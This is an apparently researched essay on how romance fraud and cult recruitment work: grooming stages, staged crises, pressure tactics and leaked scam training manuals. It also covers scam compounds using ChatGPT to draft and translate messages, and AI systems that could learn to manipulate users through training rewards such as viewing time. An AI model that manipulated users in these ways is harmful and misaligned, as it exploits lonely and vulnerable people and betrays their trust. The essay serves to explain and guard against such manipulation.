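# What Romance Fraud and Cult Recruitment Reveal About AI Manipulation

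## What romance fraud, high-control groups and manipulation are

Romance fraud is faking a romantic relationship to get money. A high-control group, which most people would call a cult, governs much of its members' conduct, information and relationships and makes it hard to leave. Both depend on manipulation, which is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement. Psychologists, criminologists and sociologists have spent decades describing how a friendly first contact turns, over weeks or months, into a ruinous commitment. Their work is relevant to artificial intelligence because chatbots now hold long, personal conversations too. A criminal can direct a chatbot to manipulate someone. A chatbot may also come to manipulate its users without anyone planning it, though philosophers disagree about whether unplanned influence counts as manipulation.

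### Romance fraud

Romance fraud goes by half a dozen names, including romance scam, dating fraud and sweetheart swindle, but scholars largely agree on its definition. *Mapping Romance Fraud Research*, a review of 41 academic papers, describes an offender who makes victims believe in a genuine relationship, usually one that begins on a dating site or social network, in order to take their money. That purpose distinguishes the crime from a bad relationship in which money happens to change hands.

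An early demand for money would scare most people off, so the offender first builds trust and intimacy, a stage called grooming. The first request may be small, but later ones are larger. The offender usually justifies these requests with a story, such as a medical emergency, a fee to release an inheritance, or a last obstacle that keeps the couple apart.

*Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes Simon, a widower who looked for company online after his wife of 43 years died. He met "Emily" almost at once. Over the next few months, the person behind that name took $800,000 from him, and he still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed. Another scammer then offered to help him recover the money for a further payment.

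In romance-baiting, offenders lead the victim into a fake investment instead of asking for gifts or loans. The common name is pig butchering, which many researchers avoid because it likens victims to livestock. The victim puts money into a trading platform that the offenders control, sees invented profits and invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the offenders demand "taxes" and "fees", and then stop replying.

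The total cost is hard to estimate. The FBI collects reports of internet crime through a centre called IC3. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from "confidence/romance" fraud at $929 million for 2025, the fifth-largest total of any crime type. Losses rose only 3 percent in 2024, to $672 million, then 38 percent in 2025, when complaints rose from 17,910 to 23,159. The average loss in 2025 was about $40,000 per complaint, roughly double the average for all the crimes in the report. People aged 60 and over filed 44 percent of the romance complaints and bore 63 percent of the losses.

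The FBI's category includes offenders who pose as friends or relatives, such as a "grandchild" in urgent need of cash, but it misses much romance fraud. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, and it counts cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, under investment. Its report lists dating apps among the places where that fraud begins but does not show how much of the $7.2 billion started with a romance. Many victims also never report the crime, often out of shame. The real cost of romance fraud is therefore probably well above $929 million.

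The figure for AI needs even more care. Only 626 of the romance complaints, with losses of $19 million, mentioned AI. The FBI applies its AI label when the complaint refers to AI, and a victim who never suspected that a program wrote the messages has no reason to mention it. The $19 million therefore includes only losses where the victim noticed AI, which may be a small share of the losses that involved it.

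### High-control groups

A high-control group may tell its members whom to marry, what to read, where to live and which relatives to stop seeing. Someone who leaves may lose friends, savings, a whole set of beliefs and much of their self-respect. Together, these losses are the exit cost. Political sects, therapy communities and sales organisations have all worked this way, as have religious groups.

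Scholars dispute the word "cult". Sociologists of religion once used it as a technical term for small, loosely organised groups outside the established traditions. During the 1970s, and especially after the mass deaths at Jonestown in 1978, it became an accusation. Many sociologists switched to "new religious movement", arguing that calling a group a "cult" condemns it before anyone has described it, puts harmless groups in the same category as murderous ones, and suggests brainwashing, which is also disputed. Critics of the newer term reply that it is too mild for harmful groups and excludes non-religious ones.

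The term "high-control" refers to what a group does, whatever it believes, but control comes in degrees. A monastery regulates its members' days more closely than many groups that newspapers call cults. Monasteries and these groups tend to differ in how much a newcomer knows before joining and how hard it is to leave.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a man wants his sister to lend him money. If he shows her his accounts and a repayment plan, and she finds them sound, he has persuaded her. If he tells her that a sister who loved him would not ask to see accounts, he is manipulating her. If he threatens to tell her employer about an old conviction unless she lends him the money, he is coercing her. The threat changes her options by making refusal worse for her, whereas the remark about love leaves them unchanged and influences how she chooses among them.

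AI researchers make much the same distinction. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, treats manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people form judgements, often covertly, whereas persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates.

Philosophers have found the middle category hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers very little besides subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine. It leaves out the brother's remark in the example, which works because his sister thinks about it. A softer version, that manipulation is hidden influence, leaves out most nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are seldom hidden from their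 target. Widening the definition to any influence that is not strictly rational includes too much, such as graphic health warnings and dressing up for a first date.

Two rival accounts do better with some of these cases. On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted suspicion, as Iago does to Othello. On the pressure account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that the doctor will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient gives in to keep the relationship pleasant. Some philosophers think either trickery or pressure is enough for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition will capture every case, because manipulation shades gradually into ordinary influence.

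The most useful suggestion for understanding romance fraud is Massimo Renzo's, that a manipulator turns the target's reasoning to the manipulator's own ends rather than switching it off. A woman who sends money because she believes her fiancé is in a foreign hospital and can't pay the bill is reasoning well from a false premise. Requiring manipulation to bypass reason would exclude much of romance fraud and most of what a chatbot could do, which seems reason enough to reject the requirement. A chatbot's words have to pass through a reader's thinking to have any effect.

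### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer gathers an enormous quantity of writing and has the program repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each round of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers to make the right answers a little more likely. The trained model can plausibly continue almost any kind of text, including a sermon, a love letter or a sales pitch. People often manipulate each other in writing, and the model learns those patterns along with the rest. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies this imitation of human text as one way a model can learn manipulative behaviour that its designers did not want.

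A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with five more questions, so the developer trains it further on ratings to make it an assistant. People, or models standing in for them, compare alternative answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as code that has to run. A business that builds a product on the model then writes standing instructions, which the model receives with every conversation and the user normally does not see. These can set a name, a tone of voice, forbidden subjects or a commercial goal. The same model can serve as a bank's help desk and as a girlfriend on a companion app, a chatbot product that its maker sells as a friend, partner or confidant.

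### Whether manipulation needs intent

A romance fraudster intends to deceive, but it is far less clear what a language model intends, if anything. If manipulation requires intent, a chatbot whose replies gradually persuade a lonely user to stop seeing friends may harm that user without manipulating them.

Requiring conscious intent looks too strict even for manipulation between people. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose view is summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it, and need not be aware of that aim. Kate Manne imagines a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she does not consciously intend to. Young children can also behave manipulatively before they can make the elaborate plans that some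 theories require.

The encyclopedia's entry then considers an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps whichever ones hold visitors longest. The algorithm could easily end up with features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could drop intent from the definition of manipulation, or keep it and accept that the algorithm does not manipulate, or does so only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk argues that the manipulator's fault is a kind of negligence, because he influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what he wants. An algorithm that selects only for time on the site fits that description fairly well. One could also ask whether its designers took enough care.

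Carroll and colleagues try to replace the question about states of mind with things an engineer might measure. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training, though it may never act on that incentive because it lacks the data or ability. It has *intent* if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this use of "intent" implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and does not relieve its designers of responsibility. They concede that researchers have no agreed way to establish that a system is planning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", argues that a model can take on different roles depending on its instructions, which makes it hard to say whose intention an experimenter has found.

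Lawyers have reason to avoid asking whether an AI system itself has intentions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes taking the intention from the designer, the product or the user, or asking only whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. The European Union's AI Act partly follows this approach. It refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but the ban can also apply when a system distorts people's behaviour without anyone intending it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which draws on the European Commission's guidelines. The ban does not apply if the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The harm must also be significant, so the threshold is high.

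If manipulation is defined by how an influence works rather than by the intent behind it, manipulation can happen by accident. Calling something manipulation then doesn't settle who is to blame. For that, it is more useful to distinguish misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to manipulate, from accident, in which manipulation arises from training or interaction without anyone intending it.

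KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a September 2026 news report on findings by the AI company Anthropic, describes a clear case of misuse. A China-based operation had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with over 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Carroll and colleagues imagine an accidental case, in which a video service's software is rewarded for viewing time. The software might learn to steer people into very long series, because viewers who have already spent hours on one tend to continue whether or not they enjoy it. A company that suspects its product does something like this and chooses not to check falls between misuse and accident, and Baron would call it reckless.

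### Why compare them, and a first caution

A romance fraudster on another continent works mostly through messages, calls and pictures, over weeks or longer, and a chatbot has much the same means. High-control groups are less similar to a chatbot. Their recruiters also talk a great deal, but they can offer a house, shared meals and a roomful of people who agree with one another, none of which a single chatbot has.

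Researchers have also divided both practices into stages, so we can ask whether an AI system could carry out each one. Sociologists have described religious conversion in stages since the 1960s. According to *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023), a review of research from 2000 to 2021, the dominant stage model for romance fraud is the psychologist Monica Whitty's Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model.

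Stage models are limited, though, because they are based largely on people who fell for the manipulation. Of the 26 studies that Lazarus and colleagues found, 15 dealt with victims, eight with offenders and only three with the general public. Whitty wrote or co-wrote nine of the 26, and two of those nine used the same data.

Interviews with only the victims of romance fraud can't show whether a tactic works. Suppose a fraudster writes to 1,000 people, declares his love to all of them within a week, and gets money from ten. A researcher who interviews those ten will hear about the early declaration every time, so it will look effective, even though the other 990 received it too. The declaration may have won over the ten, made no difference, or even driven away people who would otherwise have paid.

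Hindsight adds to the problem. *Mapping Romance Fraud Research* notes that many victims recognised only afterwards that the push to move from the dating site to private messages had served to isolate them. They may well be right, but people who know how something ended tend to see a plan in it. Some surveys do include people who were targeted but lost no money, and even they report considerable distress. Much of the writing on high-control groups, however, draws on former members. It seldom includes people who went to one dinner, found it odd and went home.

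## Romance fraud as its victims describe it

The standard account of romance fraud comes mostly from long interviews with victims. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 of them, usually for three to five hours each. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and four had lost no money but still considered themselves victims. Fourteen were women, all but one lived in the UK, and one was still in the middle of the fraud. Whitty found some participants through Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency and others through an earlier survey.

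*Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) also draws on 200 posts from an online support group, written by equal numbers of people who had and had not lost money, and on a two-hour interview with an officer from the same agency. The officer had spent four years on these cases and had questioned both offenders and victims. The paper's 20 victim interviews seem to be the same 20, because the ages, losses and mix of people match.

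One recent case left a written record to compare with all this. Linderman (2026), in *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*, describes Jean Booth, an American who was 43 and newly divorced when a man calling himself Donnie wrote to her on a dating site in January 2025. Over 237 days and 10,449 messages, she sent him more than $90,000. They never met or spoke by phone. Linderman's employer, the Associated Press, followed Booth for a year and reviewed more than 10,000 messages. Booth wrote hers before she knew how things would end, so hindsight can't have affected them. However, this is only one case, and it was chosen by journalists.

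### Two versions of the stages

Whitty first divided the fraud into five stages, as Lazarus and colleagues point out in their review, although the journal did not publish this version until 2015. She expanded it to seven stages after analysing the interviews.

| Five stages | Seven stages | Effect on the victim's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1. Hoping for an ideal partner | The victim wants the next promising person to be real |
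| 1. The profile | 2. Seeing an ideal profile | Hope fills the gaps in a thin description |
| 2. Grooming | 3. Grooming | The victim comes to trust a stranger's word over other people's |
| 3. The sting | 4. The sting | Refusing money feels like rejecting the partner |
| (part of the sting) | 5. Continuation | Money already sent becomes a reason to send more |
| 4. Sexual abuse | 6. Sexual abuse | Shame makes it harder to tell anyone |
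| 5. Revelation | (none) | The victim has to accept that the partner never existed |
| (a "second wave", not numbered) | 7. Re-victimisation | Grief and hope make a new story believable |

The seven-stage version starts earlier, with the victim's hopes, and ends with another fraud instead of the victim learning the truth. Not all victims went through every stage in order. If a victim refused to pay, the offender often went back to grooming and tried again later. Only a few victims reached the sexual abuse stage. In that stage, after taking all the money he could, the offender persuaded the victim to undress on a webcam while he stayed out of sight.

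Whitty's two papers differ on some details. In the 2013 paper, some offenders threatened to send the webcam recordings to victims' families and workplaces, but no participant in *Anatomy* reported blackmail. Both papers describe a victim who paid everything over a single weekend after about a month of grooming. If this is the same person, the papers disagree on the loss, which is over £90,000 in the 2013 paper and about £70,000 in *Anatomy*. These differences do little to weaken the account of the stages, but they are a reason not to rely on exact figures.

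### How a stranger becomes a partner

The men in the fake profiles were businessmen, professionals or army officers, often widowed and bringing up a child alone. The women looked like models, were seldom over 30 and had little money. Many victims admitted to Whitty that they would be unlikely to attract such a person in ordinary life, but hoped that this time they had. The widower's apparent wealth makes a loan look safe, and his bereavement invites sympathy. Booth's Donnie described himself as a paratrooper with a four-year-old daughter whose mother had died in a car accident. Whitty had published almost the same description more than a decade earlier.

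Some evidence for this step does not depend on victims' memories. Lazarus and colleagues summarise a 2015 study in which Christian Kopp and others examined 37 fraudulent profiles. Kopp's team found the profiles detailed enough to attract a reader but vague enough for the offender to adapt once he knew more about the victim.

Whitty explains the next step with the communication researcher Joseph Walther's idea of hyperpersonal communication, in which people who write to each other online become closer than they would in person. The writer chooses what to reveal and can polish every line. The reader doesn't see anything that might spoil the impression, such as rudeness to a waiter, and fills the gaps with favourable guesses. Both concentrate on the messages and ignore their surroundings. In an honest relationship both people idealise each other, but in romance fraud only the victim does.

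Online daters usually meet within weeks, which corrects the impressions they formed online. A fraudster who claims to be serving in Iraq or working in Nigeria can put off meeting for months. Meanwhile he becomes part of the victim's daily routine, perhaps by sending a love poem every morning and chatting for hours at night. Victims told Whitty that they read the saved messages over and over. Sixteen days after Donnie's first message, Booth wrote to him, "It feels both too soon and like we've always been here," and within three weeks she had a tattoo for him.

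Whitty describes offenders giving victims what felt like a safe place to talk. Many victims disclosed things they had never told anyone, including former partners, and they often called this part of the relationship therapeutic. Whitty does not use the term in either paper, but this resembles what Carl Rogers called "unconditional positive regard", a therapist's acceptance of a client whatever the client reveals. Victims noticed only afterwards that they had revealed much more than the offender had. The disclosures also helped the offender. Fiona, as Whitty calls the woman who lost over £90,000 in a weekend, told her suitor that she dreamed of living in France. He asked how much money she had, then proposed marriage and offered to put in the same amount.

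The scammer's acceptance feels unconditional at first, but once money is involved it depends on the victim not doubting him. Booth had told Donnie early on that past trauma made it hard for her to trust people. When she later asked for an arrival date or a photograph with the time on it, he treated the question as a symptom of that trauma. "You're spiraling," he told her, and she repeatedly apologised for her "trust issues". Lazarus and colleagues report that Cassandra Cross, Molly Dragiewicz and Kelly Richards found a similar pattern in interviews with 21 victims. The victims' accounts included eight of the nine kinds of psychological abuse on a list from domestic violence research, among them affection that depended on compliance.

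*Mapping Romance Fraud Research* summarises the work of the criminologist Elisabeth Carter, who also compares romance fraud to domestic abuse and coercive control. Carter studies the language fraudsters use. A fraudster has to keep up the romance while working towards the money, so he has to leave the victim feeling that she is in control.

Booth's first payment is an example. In February, Donnie became distant. He told her something was troubling him but was reluctant to say what, and she had to press him. Then he explained that his daughter's nanny was threatening to abandon the child unless he sent money. A man who really loved Booth and had this problem might have written much the same messages, since he might hesitate to burden her and she would press him to go on. Someone reading any one message would have little to object to. Lazarus and colleagues similarly note that software filters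 that look for a known storyline struggle with romance fraud, because offenders adapt their scripts to each target. The one study by Carter in their review covers a single fraud, so it can show how such language works but not how common it is.

### From affection to money

Towards the end of grooming, the offender may ask for a small gift, such as perfume or a mobile phone. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, after experiments that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one, partly because they want to act consistently. Whitty adds that a gift to a lover is an investment in the relationship, which makes the next request harder to refuse.

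Whitty found that the fraud then took one of four routes. In the most common, small requests led up to a crisis that needed a large sum at once. Some offenders went straight to the crisis. Others did the same but asked for less if the victim refused, and one woman's request fell from $2,000 to $300. Salespeople do this deliberately and call it the door-in-the-face technique, but Whitty thinks the fraudsters mostly used it as a fallback. In the fourth route, offenders made frequent small requests, often for a couple of years, without any crisis.

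Interviews can't establish how much a small first request helps persuade a victim to pay more later. A woman who buys a stranger a phone may become more willing to pay his hospital bill, or she may have been willing all along, and he learned this when she bought the phone. Booth's case suggests that a small first payment isn't necessary. Her first was $7,800, and some of the later ones were smaller: $3,500 for school fees, $7,600 for work on a house they would share, and $3,000 for food and medicine.

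The staged crisis pressures the victim in two ways. It appeals to a norm most decent people hold, that one helps a sick child or an injured partner, and it leaves no time to check the story. One of Whitty's interviewees had an hour and a half to find £2,500 for "diplomatic seals" on her lover's luggage, and she ran to the bank for an overdraft. On Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, she was reasoning towards someone else's ends from a false premise, and the deadline left her no chance to examine it.

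In gambling, a near-win is a losing result that looks close to a winning one, such as three lemons and an orange on a slot machine. Some researchers think near-wins keep people playing. For most victims of romance fraud, the prize is meeting the partner, and Whitty found near-wins in many of her cases. For example, a victim pays for a flight, then hears that the partner has had an accident on the way to the airport. A woman Whitty calls Pam dressed up and took a £50 taxi to meet a man who was due to arrive in a wheelchair and take her to a cocktail party, but nobody came. Booth had dates to look forward to in April, June and August. She burst into tears when Donnie told her on March 23 that he would be home on April 1, and six hours later he asked her for the school fees.

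The near-win is Whitty's interpretation, and the interviews fit it well. They also fit the sunk cost effect, in which people who have already spent a great deal spend more so as not to have wasted it. By late April, Booth also had a more practical reason to continue. She hadn't looked for somewhere to live because Donnie had asked her to move in with him, and she would be homeless on May 1 if he wasn't real. Leaving him would mean facing that, as well as giving up the money and the hope.

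### Why warnings fail

The victims Whitty interviewed asked for evidence, received boarding passes and official-looking letters, and often worked hard to check facts. One wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, but she accepted the story after the offender added a Nigerian ambassador to it. Whitty found that these accounts did not fit the elaboration likelihood model, which other scholars had used to argue that fraud works by stirring up strong feelings so that people judge by surface cues.

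Whitty prefers to explain this by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and reduce the discomfort by explaining one of them away. Booth checked Donnie's story repeatedly and explained away much of what she found. A friend in information security ran a background check and found almost no trace of him, which reassured her because he claimed to be in special operations. In April she paid for two image searches and found his photographs on the social media pages of another couple. He insisted that someone had stolen his pictures.

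Booth then drove to an address Donnie had once given her for a money transfer. There she met Elizabeth, who had believed for almost a year that Donnie was her boyfriend. Elizabeth had also been passing money on for him, including $11,500 that Booth had sent. The two women compared notes, and Donnie told each that the other was crazy. Within days Booth admitted that she still wanted to help him. When Elizabeth stopped replying, Booth began to wonder whether Elizabeth had been a victim at all.

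Dissonance only partly accounts for this, because Booth never fully explained her doubts away. In February, before she had sent any money, she told Donnie that everything he did was just what people had warned her about, and that "part of me knew the whole time". He berated her for two days and demanded an apology. She apologised and sent the $7,800. Stephen Lea and his colleagues, who studied other kinds of scam for a British consumer agency, found that some people suspected a fraud but paid anyway, because the prize was so large that even a small chance of getting it seemed worth it. Booth seems to have made a similar bet, under pressure from someone she loved. Both philosophical accounts of manipulation apply here, since Donnie came into her life through trickery but much of what followed was pressure.

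Lea's team also found that victims tended to hide what they were doing from family and friends. Victims of romance fraud are less secretive, at least at first. Whitty's interviewees often announced their love to everyone, and most heard from a friend or relative that it was a fraud. The offender then has to discredit the warning. Donnie reminded Booth that the people warning her had supported her unhappy marriage, and she started avoiding them.

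Real secrecy tends to come later, from shame or fear. Some offenders told victims that the money in the story was not entirely legal, so victims who went to the police might incriminate themselves. Others had victims transfer money between accounts, as happened with Elizabeth, and those victims had even more reason to keep quiet.

### After the truth comes out

Whitty and her colleague Tom Buchanan call the result a "double hit" because the victim loses both the money and the relationship. According to *Mapping Romance Fraud Research*, most of the victims they studied found the relationship the worse loss, and many compared it to a death. The loss is awkward to mourn because one person wrote the messages and the photographs showed another. Whitty's interviewees found it very hard to separate the two, and one went looking for the man in the photographs.

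Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) is about a man called Hunter, whose pictures romance fraudsters have used in hundreds of fake profiles over more than eight years. Some of the people they deceived have come looking for him, and others may well do the same.

Victims who can't accept the loss are vulnerable to a second fraud. In one version, the offender confesses but says he fell in love with the victim. In another, a supposed police officer in West Africa reports an arrest and offers to return the stolen money for a fee. Other victims move on to a new fake partner, and one man had fallen for more than 40. Offenders also sell one another lists of people who have paid before. Whitty reports that most of those who learned the truth from the police returned to the same fraud or fell for a new one. She recruited some of her interviewees through a crime agency,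 though, so the proportion among all victims could be quite different.

Booth joined a support group in May and texted Donnie good night after the first meeting. She reported him to the police without telling him. She kept sending him money until August, by which time she had lost her home. At her lowest, she considered suicide. Donnie drifted away once she had nothing left to send.

After that she told off any man who messaged her, until one of them admitted that he was a Nigerian posing as an Englishman and gave his name as Clinton. They talked every day, later by video, and she assured her friends that he was honest and had promised never to ask for money. In October he asked for money to buy shoes for a market stall, and three days later she sent $400. She had learned to recognise scammers who denied being scammers, and his confession seems to have won her trust where another denial would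 have failed.

### How romance-baiting changes the sequence

The evidence on romance-baiting, in which the victim pays into a fake investment, includes leaked training manuals that organisers wrote for their workers. For *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026) collected 42 manuals from public Telegram channels and analysed 26, stopping when further manuals yielded no new tactics. The manuals range from a few pages to more than 200. The manuals' writers sound like sales managers and call victims "clients".

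The researchers combine the manuals into one model with three stages, which they call by the trade's own names. In "hunting", the worker makes contact as if by accident, using a persona that suits the target, and collects facts. Nearly all the manuals that cover the whole fraud list the same five: age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles, three of which are a fair guide to wealth. "Raising" takes longest. The worker gives the target steady attention, reveals invented sorrows a little at a time and imagines a future together, down to the garden and the children's school. In "killing", the victim makes a small investment, sees a profit, can sometimes withdraw it, and then puts in far more.

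Asyalı and colleagues match these stages to seven theories from psychology and communication research. They explain hunting with theories about how people present themselves and gradually reveal more. For raising, they use theories of attachment, of love, and of how couples come to think as "we". For the last stage, they mainly use theories of motivation, especially people's wish to feel capable, connected and free to choose.

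The biggest change from Whitty's model is that the fraudster no longer claims to need rescuing from a crisis, and instead offers to teach the victim something. The payment then looks like a step towards the victim's own success and the couple's future. Whitty advised people never to send money to anyone they had met online, but someone putting money into what looks like her own trading account may not think she is doing that.

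The near-win also changes. Whitty's victims kept almost getting what they wanted, but an investor who withdraws a small profit has the money in her bank account, so the scheme seems to have passed her test. Trainees learn to remind victims that the decision is theirs, which fits Carter's remark about the victim's sense of control. The researchers think attachment is no longer central by the last stage, because the bond has already served its purpose.

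The model is neat partly because the researchers began with 38 theories and kept the seven that seemed to fit best. One manual does mention Maslow's hierarchy of needs by name, so at least one manual writer had read some popular psychology. The manuals are undated, most concern Chinese victims, and the researchers relied on translation software, with a native speaker checking the important passages. The manuals also show only what trainers want workers to do. Workers may ignore the advice, and the advice may be bad.

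### What the evidence can support

The manuals help with one weakness of Whitty's research, its reliance on hindsight. She inferred most of the offenders' intentions from the accounts of their victims and one police officer. The manuals were written to train offenders, and they show that at least some of them plan the slow build-up of trust before they meet a victim. Booth's messages show a similar sequence as it happened, but neither source can show how often the method works.

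Whitty's four non-paying victims are the closest her research comes to a comparison group. One of them broke off with a fraudster who asked for money after two weeks. During the interview it became clear that a second fraudster, who had waited more than a year before asking, was also deceiving him, and he believed that relationship was real. Whitty concludes that skilful grooming matters more than knowing about the scam, which is plausible but rests heavily on this one case.

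The review by Lazarus and colleagues shows that research on romance fraud draws on a narrow range of evidence. Apart from work in Malaysia, all the research on victims used data from the Global North. Many of the studies are small, with 20 people in Whitty's and 21 in the one by Cross and her colleagues. Of the eight studies of offenders, five used material that anyone could find online, such as profiles, messages and song lyrics. The other three collected data directly from people, all in Ghana.

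Researchers have used larger surveys to try to find out who is vulnerable, without much agreement. Buchanan and Whitty found only one psychological trait associated with being defrauded, a tendency to idealise romantic partners. In a later survey of 11,780 people, Whitty found that victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women, though she had earlier reported that men were just as likely as women to be victims. In Malaysia, people aged 25 to 45 were most at risk.

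Lazarus and colleagues also criticise the model itself because it explains fraud through the victim's psychology and largely leaves out why people commit it and what in society makes it easy. They argue that it closely resembles older descriptions of advance-fee fraud, the "Nigerian prince" type of scheme, and that Whitty neglected the mostly West African scholars who wrote them. The complaint about credit seems fair, but it doesn't show that the stages are wrong. If anything, the resemblance suggests that the later stages, with their fees and emergencies, are common to fraud in general, and that the long grooming sets romance fraud apart.

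### Which steps need more than conversation

Grooming requires little except conversation. The offender gives the victim attention every day, encourages her to confide in him, declares love and talks about the future. Much of what he does later also requires only words. He can reproach her for doubting him, discredit her friends, describe an emergency, explain why he missed the flight and, if necessary, confess. Donnie did nearly all of this by text.

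However, the words have to seem to come from someone. A false identity provides an attractive profile and an excuse for never meeting, such as a war or an oil contract. It usually requires photographs of a real person, and these exposed Donnie. But an offender doesn't always need to maintain a false identity, since Clinton dropped his and still got money.

Fraudsters use props mostly to ease their victims' doubts. Whitty's interviewees received flowers, teddy bears, forged boarding passes, and calls from people posing as doctors or diplomats. The most elaborate staging was in Ghana, where armed men held several women for days and showed them cash and gold to convince them that the fortune in the story existed. Most of the women kept paying after they returned home.

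Fraudsters always need something beyond talk to collect the money, such as a wire service, a bank account or another victim who will forward the funds. Romance-baiting requires the most resources, because its organisers have to build a convincing trading platform and keep enough cash on hand to pay out the early "profits".

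## Language models inside scam operations

The fake trading platform is one of the cheaper parts of romance-baiting. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a trafficking victim from a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, who had heard from a team leader that a copy of such a site cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping website. The conversation takes far more work, because somebody has to write to each target every day for weeks or months, and many never pay anything. A language model can write those messages, which raises the question of why criminals still use people.

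### Inside the compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel's team interviewed 145 insiders, mainly from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, and five victims from a Chinese support group. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, and most of those had survived human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and spoke only to people who were physically safe. Workers who took the job willingly and kept it had less reason to come forward, so the interviews may overstate the proportion of workers held captive, though nobody seems to doubt that many are.

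The team identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. One compound can house several companies, which have human resources departments and formal training. Managers threaten violence against workers who miss their quotas. They also keep workers in debt by overcharging for basic amenities, and one insider's bill included a charge for "breathing seaside air".

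New workers need no experience. A Malaysian trafficking victim from a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, remembered copying and pasting from scripts, but also long training in how to give a target "emotional value" and in the Enneagram, a popular system of personality types. Another survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. Most men wouldn't ask much about that business, and it suggested that she didn't need their money.

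The person writing the endearments is therefore often working for someone else, who plans the scam and takes the profit. The writer may want only to meet the quota and avoid punishment. An organisation that already treats its writers as interchangeable could replace them with software without changing much else.

### How the work is divided

Gressel and colleagues call the stages of the fraud hook, line and sinker. These closely match the "hunting", "raising" and "killing" in the training manuals that Asyalı and colleagues studied. The interviews also reveal who does what.

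In the hook, workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people through dating and social media profiles. Within the first few conversations they have to learn details including the target's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue, looking for money and for signs that the target will be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, prompt replies and little scepticism. Workers drop people who have little money, seldom answer, keep raising doubts or never warm to them. They encourage the others to move to an encrypted app, where the dating site's safeguards can't detect the fraud.

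This selection funnel affects what any success rate means. By the time workers have spent a month on someone, they have already dropped most of the people their methods would not work on. Even if half of those who remained invested, that would not show that the same methods could persuade half the population.

In the line stage, workers build trust through daily messages, much as the manuals advise. Once the target trusts them, the workers have to hand the conversation to senior staff, who take the money in the sinker stage. The target presumably doesn't notice the change, since the name and photographs stay the same.

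The researchers worked out the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and figures that human resources staff confirmed. About 260 people (87 percent) handled contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

The paper's abstract applies the 87 percent to scam labour in general, but evidence from one division can't support so broad a claim. The broader pattern has better evidence, since insiders from different compounds consistently described a handover to senior specialists who took the money. A typical operation probably has many writers and few closers, even if the exact proportion varies.

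### What the workers use AI for

From late 2024, the team also asked insiders about AI. All 34 interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models, for fear that the Chinese government was watching.

Workers mainly used ChatGPT for three jobs. It polished their rough drafts, for instance to make them sound like an upper-class professional. It translated messages, so workers could pursue people in languages they didn't speak, including Arabic, Spanish and Italian. It also wrote replies to victims' messages that workers pasted in. Scam operations also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls, so seeing the other person's face may be weaker evidence of their identity than a victim assumes.

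Drafting replies is the use of language models closest to automation. A worker who pastes the victim's messages into a model and sends back the model's replies does little more than relay messages. He can still reject a bad reply, though, and he remembers the purpose of the fraud. Some insiders described pilots in which one worker used a model to keep up several conversations at once, but fewer than 35 percent of the 34 insiders mentioned such practices.

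OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can examine the accounts it bans, so its evidence does not depend on interviews. Its *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them added AI to their existing methods instead of inventing new ones. They used it mainly to work faster and on a larger scale, and most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. This agrees well with what the insiders told Gressel's team.

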